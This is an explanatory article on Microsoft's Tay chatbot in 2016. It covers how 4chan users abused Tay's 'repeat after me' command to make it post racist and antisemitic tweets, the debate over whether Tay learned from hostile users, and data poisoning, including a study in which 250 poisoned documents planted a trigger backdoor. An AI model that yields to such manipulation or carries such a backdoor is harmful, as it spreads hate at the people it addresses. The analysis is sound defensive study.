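# Hacker News on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, March 2016

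## Tay's day on Twitter and what Hacker News is

Tay was a chatbot, a program that holds conversations in text. Microsoft put it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about sixteen hours later, after users got it to post racist, antisemitic and sexist messages. The bot posted as @TayandYou in the voice of a young American woman, and Microsoft had designed it to keep learning from the people who talked to it. This raised the question, for anyone who builds software, of what happens when a system learns from a public that wants it to fail. Programmers discussed the affair on sites including Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

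### What Microsoft built

Microsoft's Technology and Research group built Tay with the team behind its Bing search engine. According to the bot's web page, which Snopes quoted at length, Tay was meant for research on "conversational understanding" and aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. The page also included the promise "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, had used almost the same words before the release, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. On launch day a spokeswoman told CNNMoney (2016) that Tay was just for entertainment, though whatever it learned would "inform future products".

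Microsoft was vague about what "smarter" meant. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the company had not described the techniques behind the bot. Microsoft did promise some personalisation, and OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* listed nickname, gender, favourite food, zip code and relationship status among the details Tay would use. "Smarter" could therefore mean that Tay got better at talking to each user, or that each user's messages changed how it talked to everybody. Microsoft's launch material did not separate the two, although the second is far more dangerous because one hostile user can spoil the bot for the rest.

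Early chatbots such as Joseph Weizenbaum's Eliza followed narrow scripts that a programmer had written. Tay relied on machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from a large body of examples, called training data. Tay's training data was anonymised public data, plus material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Tay was then meant to find further patterns in its conversations with the public and imitate them in later ones. Engineers call this online learning, because the system updates while it is in use. Learning such patterns does not give a system an understanding of what the words mean. As New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) explains, a system like Tay can identify "the Holocaust" as a noun and link it to other words without any knowledge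 of the event or of why people speak of it with care.

A filter is a rule or program that blocks certain words, topics or messages, either before a system learns from them or before it posts them. Microsoft said it had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" the public data, which is filtering of the first kind, done before launch. Reports disagree about whether Tay also had the second kind. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* concluded from the posts that the developers had put no filters on Tay's vocabulary. That conclusion looks too strong, because sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that the bot had some filters for vulgarity, and New America mentions prepared answers on sensitive subjects such as the death of Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014. Users found ways around the filters. In one exchange described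 by BuzzFeed News, Tay declined to comment on an antisemitic prompt until the user switched to the repeat command, a "repeat after me" instruction that made the bot post a user's words as its own.

### From the first tweet to the last

The first tweet was a "hello world" greeting with a globe emoji in place of the "o". Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* puts it at 8:14 in the morning. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot and the internet gave it a crash course in racism* (2016) has 1:14 in the afternoon, which is the same minute if the first source used US Eastern time and the second, a Nigerian site, used Lagos time. People could talk to Tay on Twitter and on two messaging services, Kik and GroupMe. (It had profiles on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat too, but did not answer anyone there.)

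The early conversations were mostly harmless. CNNMoney's reporter found some of Tay's replies unsettlingly like a sarcastic teenager's, but long answers arrived within a second, which showed it was a bot. Tay could tell the time in Australia, but rapid, random questions confused it.

Around 2 pm Eastern, nearly six hours after Tay's launch, someone started a thread about the bot on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. According to IEEE Spectrum, the poster linked to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Know Your Meme counted 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations with Tay, many of which repeated the board's usual themes, such as praise of Hitler. Users of a similar forum, 8chan, also took part, and BuzzFeed News reported that others joined in once they saw that Tay would say almost anything.

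It is harder to say how much of the damage the 4chan thread caused. None of these accounts gives a time for the first offensive post, so they don't show whether it came before or after 2 pm. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) says people began sending abusive remarks "pretty soon" after the launch. Tay also produced some bad output without any campaign. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that its writer teased Tay on the Wednesday for failing to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's, and got back a remark about Swift and rape. Microsoft spoke of a "coordinated effort by some users" but did not elaborate, as Tennery and Chereus (2016) pointed out in *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets*. The thread certainly sent Tay a crowd with a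 purpose, but it probably does not explain all of the bad output.

AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) reported that Tay's posts included support for Nazis and for Donald Trump, sexual comments, and insults aimed at women and black people. Other reports add Holocaust denial, calls for genocide and conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some posts targeted individuals. The game developer Zoë Quinn, long a target of online harassment, shared a screenshot in which the bot insulted her. Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and users gave it Hitler's face. Tay's posts were inconsistent, and The Verge found that within fifteen hours it had called feminism a "cancer" and had also posted "i love feminism now".

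Microsoft's staff seem to have stepped in at some point on the Wednesday. Users had been pushing Tay to endorse Gamergate, an online movement notorious for harassing women in gaming, and at first it did. Then it began sending nearly identical replies condemning the movement. In *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), the Washington Post took this as a sign that the team, which included editorial staff, was correcting the bot by hand. This is a reasonable inference from the change in Tay's replies.

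Tay posted its last message of the run just past midnight: "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". The run had begun at 8:14 am and lasted about sixteen hours, the figure that later accounts give. On Thursday Microsoft said it had taken the bot offline to make adjustments. Microsoft apologized on Friday 25 March in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

Microsoft was meanwhile deleting tweets. Know Your Meme says the deletions started on Wednesday, while The Verge says Thursday morning. Business Insider still saw many offensive posts online, but AFP reported that all of them were gone. Most likely, the clean-up took hours and reporters checked at different stages. Microsoft also blocked users who had provoked the posts, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, and by 31 March it had made the account private.

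It is hard to work out what went wrong because much of the surviving evidence is screenshots, which can easily leave out the message Tay was answering. The people baiting the bot took many of these screenshots. A Microsoft spokesperson declined to confirm to Quartz that any particular tweet was real.

### The two figures that everyone repeats

Most accounts say that Tay sent over 96,000 tweets, and many add that it had 50,000 followers.

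The figure of 96,000 tweets is well supported. The Verge and MIT Technology Review both gave it on 24 March, and IEEE Spectrum's "more than 95,000" is close. New America and Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, which are later, are weaker support because both cite The Verge. Over sixteen hours, 96,000 tweets is 6,000 an hour, or 100 a minute. No person could type that fast, but a program that answers thousands of people within a second could. When Microsoft switched the account back on by mistake a week later, it sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, almost three times that rate.

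But the figure covers everything Tay posted, including jokes and requests for selfies. None of these reports includes a count of the offensive tweets. IEEE Spectrum calls their share "a troubling percentage" without giving a number. A thousand offensive posts would have been enough to cause Microsoft serious trouble, but only about one in a hundred of Tay's tweets.

On the day after Tay's launch, MIT Technology Review reported that it had "over 50,000" followers, which is the figure people quote. Wikipedia gives more than 200,000 by 30 March, so most of the followers came after that first count, when Tay was already in the news for its behaviour.

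### How Hacker News works

Hacker News users submit links or questions, and other users vote them up and comment on them. Each reply appears below the comment it answers. A submission and its comments make up a thread.

Software decides the order of the front page. The FAQ of Hacker News gives the basic rule, which is to divide a story's points by a power of its age:

score = points / age^g

*How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) explains that the exponent g is called gravity. If g is 1.8, for example, a story twice as old as its neighbour needs about 3.5 times as many points to rank equally, so even popular stories sink quickly. The 2013 analysis also found that the software recalculated a story's score only when somebody voted for it or when it was the one story picked at random from the top 50 every 30 seconds. A story could therefore stay in the wrong place for many minutes.

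Ranking also depends on factors other than votes and age. The FAQ (in wording more recent than 2016) lists user flags, anti-abuse software, software that demotes overheated discussions, extra weight for or against certain accounts and sites, and moderator action. No one can downvote stories, but users can downvote comments if they have enough karma, which is roughly the upvotes on their posts minus the downvotes. Wikipedia's *Hacker News* gives the threshold as 501 points for downvoting and 30 for flagging a comment.

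The Hacker News guidelines also shape the discussion. They welcome whatever "good hackers" would find interesting (hackers here are keen programmers, not people who break into computers). They exclude most politics and most of what would make the TV news, unless it is evidence of "some interesting new phenomenon". Tay was arguably both TV news and an interesting new phenomenon. Y Combinator's *New Hacker News Guideline* asks users to avoid gratuitous negativity, including piling on to other people's mistakes. This discourages plain mockery of Microsoft but leaves room for a detailed account of what the company got wrong.

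Hacker News readers' opinions of Tay matter mainly because many of them build software, and the open questions about Tay were practical: whether to let a bot learn from live input, what to block, and how to test for malice before a launch. Companies were already running chatbots in the spring of 2016. CNNMoney mentioned bots on Kik that gave fashion tips and a Facebook assistant, M, that booked restaurants. Someone who had run a bot in public could say from experience whether Microsoft should have foreseen the trouble. Outside programmers did not have Tay's code, so they were also guessing about how the bot worked, though with more relevant knowledge than most people.

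A comment's place at the top of a thread is poor evidence of what programmers in general believed. The voters are only those readers who opened the thread and chose to vote, and they may upvote a comment because they agree with it, find it funny or learned something from it. Readers also see the top comments first, and many never scroll further, so an early comment with a few quick votes collects more than a better one posted three hours later. Because replies are nested, a sharp rebuttal sinks along with the comment it rebuts. Only established users can downvote, and moderators can step in. For these reasons, the ranking doesn't show what share of readers held a view, let alone what share of programmers did. A high place does show that somebody made the argument and that some readers thought it worth a vote.

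## What Tay learned from users and what it only repeated

Microsoft did not publish Tay's design, so outsiders had to infer from a post why the bot had posted it. An offensive tweet could come about in three ways. A user could dictate it with the repeat command. Tay could pick up words from one user and later use them with another, which is online learning. Or the words could have been in the bot before launch, either in its training data or in lines its staff had written.

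In a complete record of the day, these would leave different traces:

| Source of the words | Message just before the tweet | Where else the words turn up | Earliest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat command | "Repeat after me", then the text itself | Nowhere, unless someone dictates them again | When a user first finds the command |
| Online learning | An ordinary question or remark | In other users' messages earlier that day | Some time after hostile messages begin |
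| Material in the bot before launch | An ordinary question or remark | In posts or scripts from before 23 March | The first minute |

The Twitter thread alone doesn't show whether Tay learned a reply from users after launch or took it from material it had before launch. Only an earlier copy of the words can distinguish the two. Tay may also have built new sentences out of fragments, and then a search for the whole sentence would find nothing.

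### The repeat command

The evidence is strongest for the repeat command, because the instruction is visible above the tweet. According to *Repeat After Me* (2016), a flyingpenguin blog post by the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer, an attacker wrote "repeat after me", Tay agreed to try, the attacker sent something offensive, and Tay posted it. The attacker then took a screenshot of only that last post, which made the words look like Tay's own.

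Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation", but he gave no count and described the sample he posted as small and non-random. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets but concluded only that "many" of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. Business Insider wrote that users got offensive comments this way in some instances but not all. It seems safe to say that many of the nastiest tweets were copied, but the claim that the cause was "almost always" dictation depends on Ottenheimer's unpublished analysis alone.

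Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, worked out a timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He found that a Twitter user discovered the command by accident at about 16:50 on the Wednesday and that instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later. His times are probably Pacific, because he has the 4chan thread starting at 11:00 and other accounts have it starting at about 2 pm Eastern. If so, the instructions went up at 7:55 pm Eastern, nearly twelve hours after Tay's first tweet and a little over four hours before its last.

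That gives a rough way to sort the tweets, since people following the 4chan instructions can't have produced anything Tay posted before the instructions appeared. Someone else could have found the command earlier and kept quiet, though. In the earlier hours, Thomas saw people baiting Tay more or less at random, with results they found funny, but he did not think they had corrupted the bot.

Thomas first wrote that dictated text went into Tay's language system, which could then reuse it in later conversations. If so, users could have used the command to teach the bot as well as to make it say something once. He withdrew this claim in an update, after searching and finding no evidence that Tay reused dictated text. He now thought that Tay only echoed the words on request. His original claim is left without support, though his search is only modest evidence against it, since Microsoft was deleting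 tweets and a search for whole sentences would miss reused fragments.

Microsoft's apology blamed people who "exploited a vulnerability" but did not mention Tay's "repeat after me" command. Thomas thought the command was too much like an order for a chatbot to have learned from chat, and guessed that developers had written it for testing and forgotten to remove it. In a follow-up post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced it to ALICE, a free chatbot that runs on hand-written rules. He had found a public file of ALICE rules with entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this".

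The phrase "repeat after me" is weak evidence of a link between Tay and ALICE. ALICE's rule for the phrase is to refuse and tell the user to have a conversation instead of playing word games. The live copy of ALICE that Thomas tried answered it with three dots, and echoed text only in response to "repeat this". Tay did repeat what users wrote after "repeat after me", but any programmer might choose that phrase. Ottenheimer called Thomas's findings "scientific proof", but Thomas presented them as inference and said he had no access to Tay's code.

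The repeating game was more likely an ordinary hand-written feature. Microsoft already ran a Chinese chatbot called XiaoIce, and the company's paper on it, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), describes a mixture of learned parts and rules. Certain phrases trigger "skills", such as a weather report or a tongue-twister game. Microsoft could easily have added a repeating game to a system like that without borrowing from ALICE.

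### Replies that nobody dictated

Tay also posted offensive tweets that nobody had asked it to repeat. New America quotes an exchange in which a user asked whether the Holocaust happened and Tay answered that it was made up. The Verge tried "Bruce Jenner", the former name of the athlete and television personality Caitlyn Jenner, and found Tay calling her a hero and a beautiful woman in one reply and denying that she was a woman in another. One would expect such contradictions from a bot that reuses different people's sentences on the same subject, but they don't show when it got those sentences.

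The best-known case is Tay's reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais. When a user asked "is Ricky Gervais an atheist?", Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The conversation had been unremarkable until then. IEEE Spectrum cites this reply as an example of how Tay "internalized" language that trolls had taught it and then used it unprompted.

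The reply is good evidence that the repeat command was not the only source. Thomas argued that the command was the main cause, but he found the thread in Google's cache and accepted that this tweet was an exception. The exception is hard to dismiss because he was reading the thread itself, not a troll's screenshot. Ottenheimer dismissed it as an illogical sequence from a determined attacker, but other lines in the chat, such as "new phone who dis?", do not fit that explanation.

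IEEE Spectrum goes from saying that nobody dictated the sentence to saying that trolls taught it to Tay. Supporting the second claim would take a user's message from earlier on 23 March that linked Gervais, atheism or a similar target to Hitler in much the same words, and IEEE Spectrum does not cite one. Thomas thought the sentence was fairly typical of a program drawing on a large body of text. In his reading, Tay had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, then attached them to the wrong person. He pointed out that a question about whether Gervais was a Christian might have produced the same sentence with Jesus as the inventor of Christianity. People had been arguing online about Hitler and atheism for years before Tay, so its training data could easily have contained these associations. The reply is therefore about equally consistent with Tay learning from users and with it drawing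 on older data.

Accounts of how Tay handled users' messages do not settle the matter either. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. That would not lead Tay to use a troll's language with the person asking about Gervais. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, said Microsoft designed Tay to put users' text into public tweets as well as personal replies, by "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words". He doubted that "learning" was the right word for this. The online-learning explanation requires a mechanism like this, but Hammond did not work on Tay and gave no source for his description.

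### What was in the bot before launch

The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity disputed the press's account in *TayAndYou*. He argued that the bot was "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet" because its training data was already full of bad material, and that Tay may not have done any online learning. His main evidence is a reply that looks witty but also appears in a post from a month earlier, so users on launch day can't have taught it to Tay. Merity added that most of the replies that drew attention, whether clever or offensive, were almost exact repeats of old text.

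The matching pair shows that Tay could reproduce text from before its launch, but it is only one example, and of clever output. Merity gives no examples or count for the offensive output, so his headline claim is plausible but mostly unsupported. His point about volume supports it somewhat, because with so many tweets and almost no human checking, even rare bad material would have surfaced.

Merity guessed that Tay ran on a recurrent neural network, a program that composes a reply one word at a time, but said he was speculating. Such a network can repeat old text word for word if it overfits, meaning that it memorises its examples instead of learning general patterns from them. A bot that looks up stored replies can repeat text exactly even when it is working properly, and XiaoIce, Tay's sister bot, worked that way at the time. The XiaoIce paper dates the bot's neural generator to the version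 of August 2017. Before that, XiaoIce searched a database of paired messages and replies, taken from social networks, forums and comment sections, for a reply that suited what the user had just written. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, likewise called it "a search engine". The anonymous claim is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with Merity's pair and with XiaoIce's design. Tay probably looked up many of its replies too, although the two bots may have differed.

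XiaoIce also shows how a bot can combine old data with online learning. After its launch in 2014, Microsoft added the bot's own conversations to its database, filtering out inappropriate content and replies that did not suit its character. By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. If Tay had a similar database, how soon it could repeat users' words depended on how often Microsoft updated it. During its sixteen hours online, Tay could have repeated a troll's words the same afternoon if Microsoft added new conversations every few minutes, but not if it added them overnight.

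### How many hostile messages it takes

A toy example shows why the source of the words matters. This is not Tay's design. Suppose that a bot keeps a list of replies for each topic, adds every user's message to the list, and picks a reply at random. If a topic has n harmless replies and users add h hostile ones, the chance of a hostile reply is

h / (h + n)

Eighty hostile messages make up 80% of the total on a topic that already had 20 replies, but about 0.8% on one that had 10,000. A small group can therefore take over an obscure topic in minutes while hardly affecting a popular one, and the group can choose the topic. The repeat command needs only one message, whatever the topic, and changes no stored data.

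The damage lasts longer if the bot also stores its own replies. Suppose it answers 900 questions on the small topic and adds each answer to the list. On average, the list then holds 800 hostile replies and 200 harmless ones, so the hostile share is still 80%. Adding 80 new harmless messages to the original list would have cut that share to 44%, but adding them to the longer list cuts it only to 74%.

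Adding hostile messages to such a list is data poisoning, which means deliberately supplying bad examples to a system that learns from them. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI, defines it as modifying a model's data or its labels. The repeat command does neither, so Tay is a case of poisoning only if it also learned from the abuse. The surviving tweets don't establish that it did, though reference works tend to assume so. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* says that hostile tweets eventually led Tay to generate similar content, and INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, puts Tay first in its list of prominent real-world poisoning cases.

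Poisoning works on modern language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of different sizes on data that included a few poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Unlike in the toy example, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. A likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere in the clean text, so the poisoned documents have no harmless replies to compete with. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

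These attackers would have to plant documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them. The developer can inspect the data and test the finished model before anyone uses it. The makers of a bot that learns online don't get that chance, and its attackers can see within seconds what works.

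## Lessons that programmers drew at the time

In the days after Tay's launch, programmers suggested several ways to test or restrain a bot before the public could spoil it. Searches turned up no Hacker News thread about Tay from March 2016, so the arguments here come from blogs, interviews and two other forums. On Slashdot, a technology news site, Penguinisto's *Microsoft's 'Teen Girl' AI Experiment Becomes a 'Neo-Nazi Sex Robot'* drew 572 comments. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI, users discussed *What can we learn from Microsoft’s Tay*.

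### Whether Microsoft should have expected the abuse

Many of the programmers thought Tay's failure was predictable. One Slashdot commenter called the outcome "pretty much inevitable" once people knew that the bot learned from them. Another compared Tay to a four-year-old sent into a seedy bar. But they were writing after the bot had failed, and almost any failure looks obvious in hindsight, so the earlier cases they could point to are better evidence that it was predictable.

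Tay had several precedents. In 2014 Anthony Garvan made Bot or Not?, a game in which players guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. According to NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay*, the game went viral on Reddit and its bot turned racist. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, recalled a Coca-Cola Twitter bot that had also gone wrong. The botmaker Allison Parrish, quoted in the newsletter Exolymph, wrote that there were "YEARS of precedents" and that even the least experienced botmaker understood the problems better than Tay's team did.

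The best counterexample came from a Slashdot commenter, who said the results had been quite different with Cleverbot, a chatbot that also learns from its users. Learning from the public evidently doesn't have to end in disaster. But Cleverbot talks to people one at a time on its own website, so usually only the person who provokes a vile reply sees it. Tay's replies were public and came from an account openly tied to Microsoft.

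LessWrong users disagreed about testing. One said that Microsoft would have had to predict how the 4chan crowd would treat the bot, which seemed hard. Others answered that Microsoft could have run an internal trial and invited its own staff to abuse Tay, much as companies pay people to attack their own networks. This is a good answer, because testers can stumble on an attack without predicting it. Testers with a list of Tay's features could also have tried the repeat command in the first few minutes, while Twitter users seem to have taken nearly twelve hours to find it.

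### What a filter would have caught

Several critics wanted Microsoft to restrict what Tay could say. Azeem Azhar, a technology writer whom Ingram quoted, suggested a blacklist of terms and a narrower range of replies. Ftrain's *Tay, This Week’s It Bot* quotes Ben Brown, whose start-up made bots, asking why Tay had no topic filter to stop it from talking about Hitler.

The designer Caroline Sinders wanted Tay to have prepared answers on sensitive subjects. In an essay reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Sinders noted that Microsoft had written such answers about Eric Garner but not about domestic violence, Gamergate or rape. Sinders considered it a design flaw if people could teach a bot to be racist.

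These proposals would have had different effects. A list of slurs is the simplest filter, but it would have missed "feminism is cancer", which contains no slur. According to the Lincoln Daily News (2016), Tay posted that phrase in reply to a user who had said the same thing, and answered another user's claim with "Okay ... jews did 9/11". The table compares three simple rules on those posts and on two mentioned earlier.

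| Tay's post | List of slurs | List of banned topics | Ban on repeating the user's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "feminism is cancer" | Lets it through | Stops it if "feminism" is on the list | Stops it |
| "Okay ... jews did 9/11" | Lets it through | Stops it if "9/11" is on the list | Stops it |
| The reply linking Ricky Gervais to Hitler | Lets it through | Stops it if "Hitler" is on the list | Lets it through |
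| "i love feminism now" | Lets it through | Stops it if "feminism" is on the list | Depends on what the user wrote |

The topic list does best on the offensive posts, and Brown's suggestion alone would have stopped the Gervais reply. But it also stops the harmless post in the last row. A ban on the word "Holocaust" would likewise block both a denial and a correct answer to someone who asked whether it happened. *Let's Talk About Race*, by Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, discusses this problem with blacklists, using a word filter by the botmaker Darius Kazemi as an example. Refusing to discuss genocide seems a minor drawback for an entertainment bot, but it would be a much bigger one for a bot that people use to look things up.

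Filters also miss things. Rob Dubbin, who ran a Twitter bot called Olivia Taters, told the technology site Motherboard that the bot would sometimes say something that got past his filter, and that this was just how algorithms work (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). If a bot gets past its filter by chance, it will do so more often when people are trying to make it. A filter would therefore have reduced Tay's offensive tweets, perhaps by a lot, but someone would still have had to watch for the rest.

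### Human review and a slower release

Most of the botmakers Motherboard interviewed deleted offensive tweets by hand. Dubbin did this often but thought it took "effort and policing at a small scale", and Motherboard concluded that his approach would be impossible at the rate Tay tweeted.

That is true for one person with a hobby, but Microsoft could probably have reviewed Tay's posts by hand. If a reviewer needed five seconds to approve or reject a post, nine reviewers working at once could have kept up with Tay's average of 100 tweets a minute. When Tay came back by mistake, it reached 280 a minute, which would have required 24 reviewers. The main drawback is that Tay's answers would no longer have arrived within a second. Azhar proposed moderating by hand only for the first few days, which would have limited the delay to the period when Microsoft knew least about how people would behave.

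Another suggestion came from a Slashdot commenter, whose post got the site's top score of 5. The bot would reply to anyone but learn only from people on a select list, which its makers would expand gradually while watching how the bot changed. This is a sensible defence against data poisoning, because a crowd from 4chan could talk to the bot all day without changing its stored data. However, it would do nothing about the repeat command or bad material already in the bot before launch, so it might have prevented only a small part of what happened on 23 March.

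Botmakers can catch offensive material before launch by checking the source it comes from. In *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard* (2016), the botmaker Parker Higgins recounts wanting to make a bot from old popular songs that the New York Public Library had digitised. He dropped the project because much of the sheet music turned out to be extremely racist. Microsoft had far too much data for anyone to read it all, but its staff could have read a sample or searched the data for mentions of Hitler.

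### Mimicry and harm

Some programmers thought the press had misunderstood Tay. One LessWrong user described it as a software parrot that had no idea what a Nazi was, and another cited Merity's argument that the bot was only repeating old training data. A third asked readers to imagine devout researchers whose chatbot had learned to blaspheme. The researchers would presumably not conclude that the program had lost its faith. The criticism is fair when applied to headlines that called Tay a neo-Nazi, but some reporters had made the same point. Business Insider, for example, wrote that the racism was not a product of Tay itself.

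The posts were not necessarily harmless, because Tay also sent messages to people who had not asked for them. A Slashdot commenter who had watched the 4chan campaign found it very funny and compared it to making a calculator spell a rude word, but a calculator shows the word only to the person holding it. Before the worst of the abuse began, Tay replied uninvited to Parrish, who had merely shared a post that mentioned the account. Parrish blocked it and complained that it broke Twitter's rules for automated accounts. A rule that Tay may answer only people who address it directly would have prevented this, whereas a word filter would not.

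Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, argued that designers have failed if they don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" (TechCentral.ie, 2016). Kazemi already designed his bots with that question in mind. *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes an interview in which he said he made them seem "as inhuman and alien as possible", because a cruel remark hurts less when it plainly comes from a machine. Microsoft instead gave Tay the voice of a teenager who wanted to be your friend.

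LessWrong's users also disagreed about whether Tay was relevant to controlling much more capable AI. Several said it had almost no relevance, because a program without goals or any grasp of the world fails in different ways from one that has both. One user replied that the people were the interesting part, because those who develop, promote and fund systems like Tay are comparable to those who would build the powerful ones. That argument seems better, since internal attack teams, human review and a gradual release were available to Microsoft in March 2016, and none of them required a better algorithm.

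## Microsoft's apology and who was responsible

Microsoft explained Tay's behaviour three times in two days, and its wording about users got harsher each time. On Thursday 24 March it told reporters that Tay was a machine learning project and that "some of its responses are inappropriate". A fuller version on Know Your Meme adds that the responses were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". In a second statement that day, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published the apology. He called the effort a "coordinated attack" and admitted a mistake, which Microsoft had not done in either earlier statement.

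### Filters and tests

In Microsoft's apology, Lee wrote that the company had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay. He did not describe the filters or give any results. He wrote that the stress tests were "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". A bot can pass that kind of test with friendly users and still be easy to abuse. He also wrote that Microsoft had prepared for "many types of abuses", but he gave no examples.

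Reports conflict on whether Tay had filters. Ingram wrote that Microsoft apparently had no automated filters on specific terms, including racist labels and common expletives. WGBH (2016) reported that developers usually teach chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler" and "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard. Both seem to have inferred this from the tweets. But BuzzFeed News's sources described vulgarity filters, and Tay had prepared answers about Eric Garner.

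These accounts are compatible if the filters covered only some of the ways text could get into a tweet. The Register (2016) quotes one tweet that begins "I fucking hate feminists", so the vulgarity filter missed some posts. It may have checked Tay's own replies but not text that users dictated with the repeat command. Lee's "a lot of filtering" could still be true, since Microsoft may have done much of it by cleaning the training data before launch. But Tay evidently had no reliable block on praise of Hitler.

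### XiaoIce as a guide to America

Lee's reason for trying a bot in the United States was the success of XiaoIce, which "some 40 million people" were using in China. Some later accounts give the figure as 40 million conversations, which is almost certainly a mistake. Microsoft again gave it as users in December 2016. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) reported more than 100 million users and 30 billion conversation turns, with an average of 23 turns per session in China. That comes to about 1.3 billion conversations, or 13 per user, while 40 million conversations would have been only one for each person Lee counted.

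XiaoIce's popularity didn't show that a similar bot would be safe on Twitter. According to Lee, Microsoft wondered whether such a bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment", which is a question about whether people would enjoy it rather than whether they would attack it.

Peter Bright of Ars Technica, quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us*, suspected that Chinese censorship had protected XiaoIce. Censors delete forbidden messages, and users hold back because they could lose their accounts. This is plausible for China, but Japan has no comparable censorship, and Microsoft had run a similar bot there, Rinna, since July 2015. BuzzFeed News reported that the company had never seen anything like Tay's trouble in either country. Perhaps nobody in Japan had organised an attack on Rinna. If so, Rinna's good record,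 too, was weak evidence of how well Tay would withstand one.

### The unnamed vulnerability

"Coordinated attack" is a fair description of the 4chan campaign, but Lee went too far in attributing all of the offensive tweets to it. The MIT Technology Review writer who got the remark about Taylor Swift had done little to provoke it.

Lee wrote that the attackers "exploited a vulnerability" but did not say what it was. He may have meant the repeat command, a single feature that Microsoft could simply remove, and his phrase "the specific vulnerability" fits this reading. He could also have meant that Tay learned from hostile users. Learning from users was the main thing Microsoft had advertised about the bot, and that flaw would be much harder to fix.

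Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, pointed towards the second reading in an interview with Quartz in September 2016. He said he had learned from Tay to build AI that is "resilient to attacks", including a "corpus attack", a form of data poisoning that pollutes the text a system learns from. This is the closest Microsoft has come in public to saying that users poisoned Tay. However, Nadella was speaking loosely about what AI systems need in general, so the remark is only modest evidence of what happened to Tay.

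Microsoft had a good reason not to give details on 25 March, because it was still working on the flaw and other people could have used the details to exploit it. But without them, other developers could not check their own bots for the same problem.

### Taking responsibility while blaming attackers

The BBC's *Tay* noted that Microsoft had apologised while making clear that Tay's views were "a result of nurture, not nature". These positions are compatible, just as a bank that leaves its vault open and the thief who robs it are both at fault. Calling the event an attack can even make the company look worse if it should have expected one.

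Lee accepted "full responsibility" only "for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", but Microsoft could have switched Tay off sooner without having foreseen it. Tay kept posting for about ten hours after the 4chan thread began, which at its average rate means roughly 60,000 tweets.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) raised this problem in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, replying to Lee's post. They found it unclear how closely Microsoft had been watching Tay, and whether it acted because of the tweets or the public's complaints. They argued that human monitoring would have kept all the offensive behaviour out of public view. That is true only if staff approve each tweet before it appears, since otherwise they can only delete tweets afterwards.

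Their main argument is that nobody can be confident how software will behave if it changes itself in response to its users, so its developers should expect surprises and protect the public from them. "Ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse", they wrote. On this view Lee apologised for the wrong thing, because Microsoft only had to foresee that something unexpected was likely, not this particular attack.

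This is right about learning software in general, but less clearly right about Tay. To the extent that the damage came from users dictating what Tay said, Microsoft's failure was simpler and harder to excuse, because routine testing could have exposed the repeat command.

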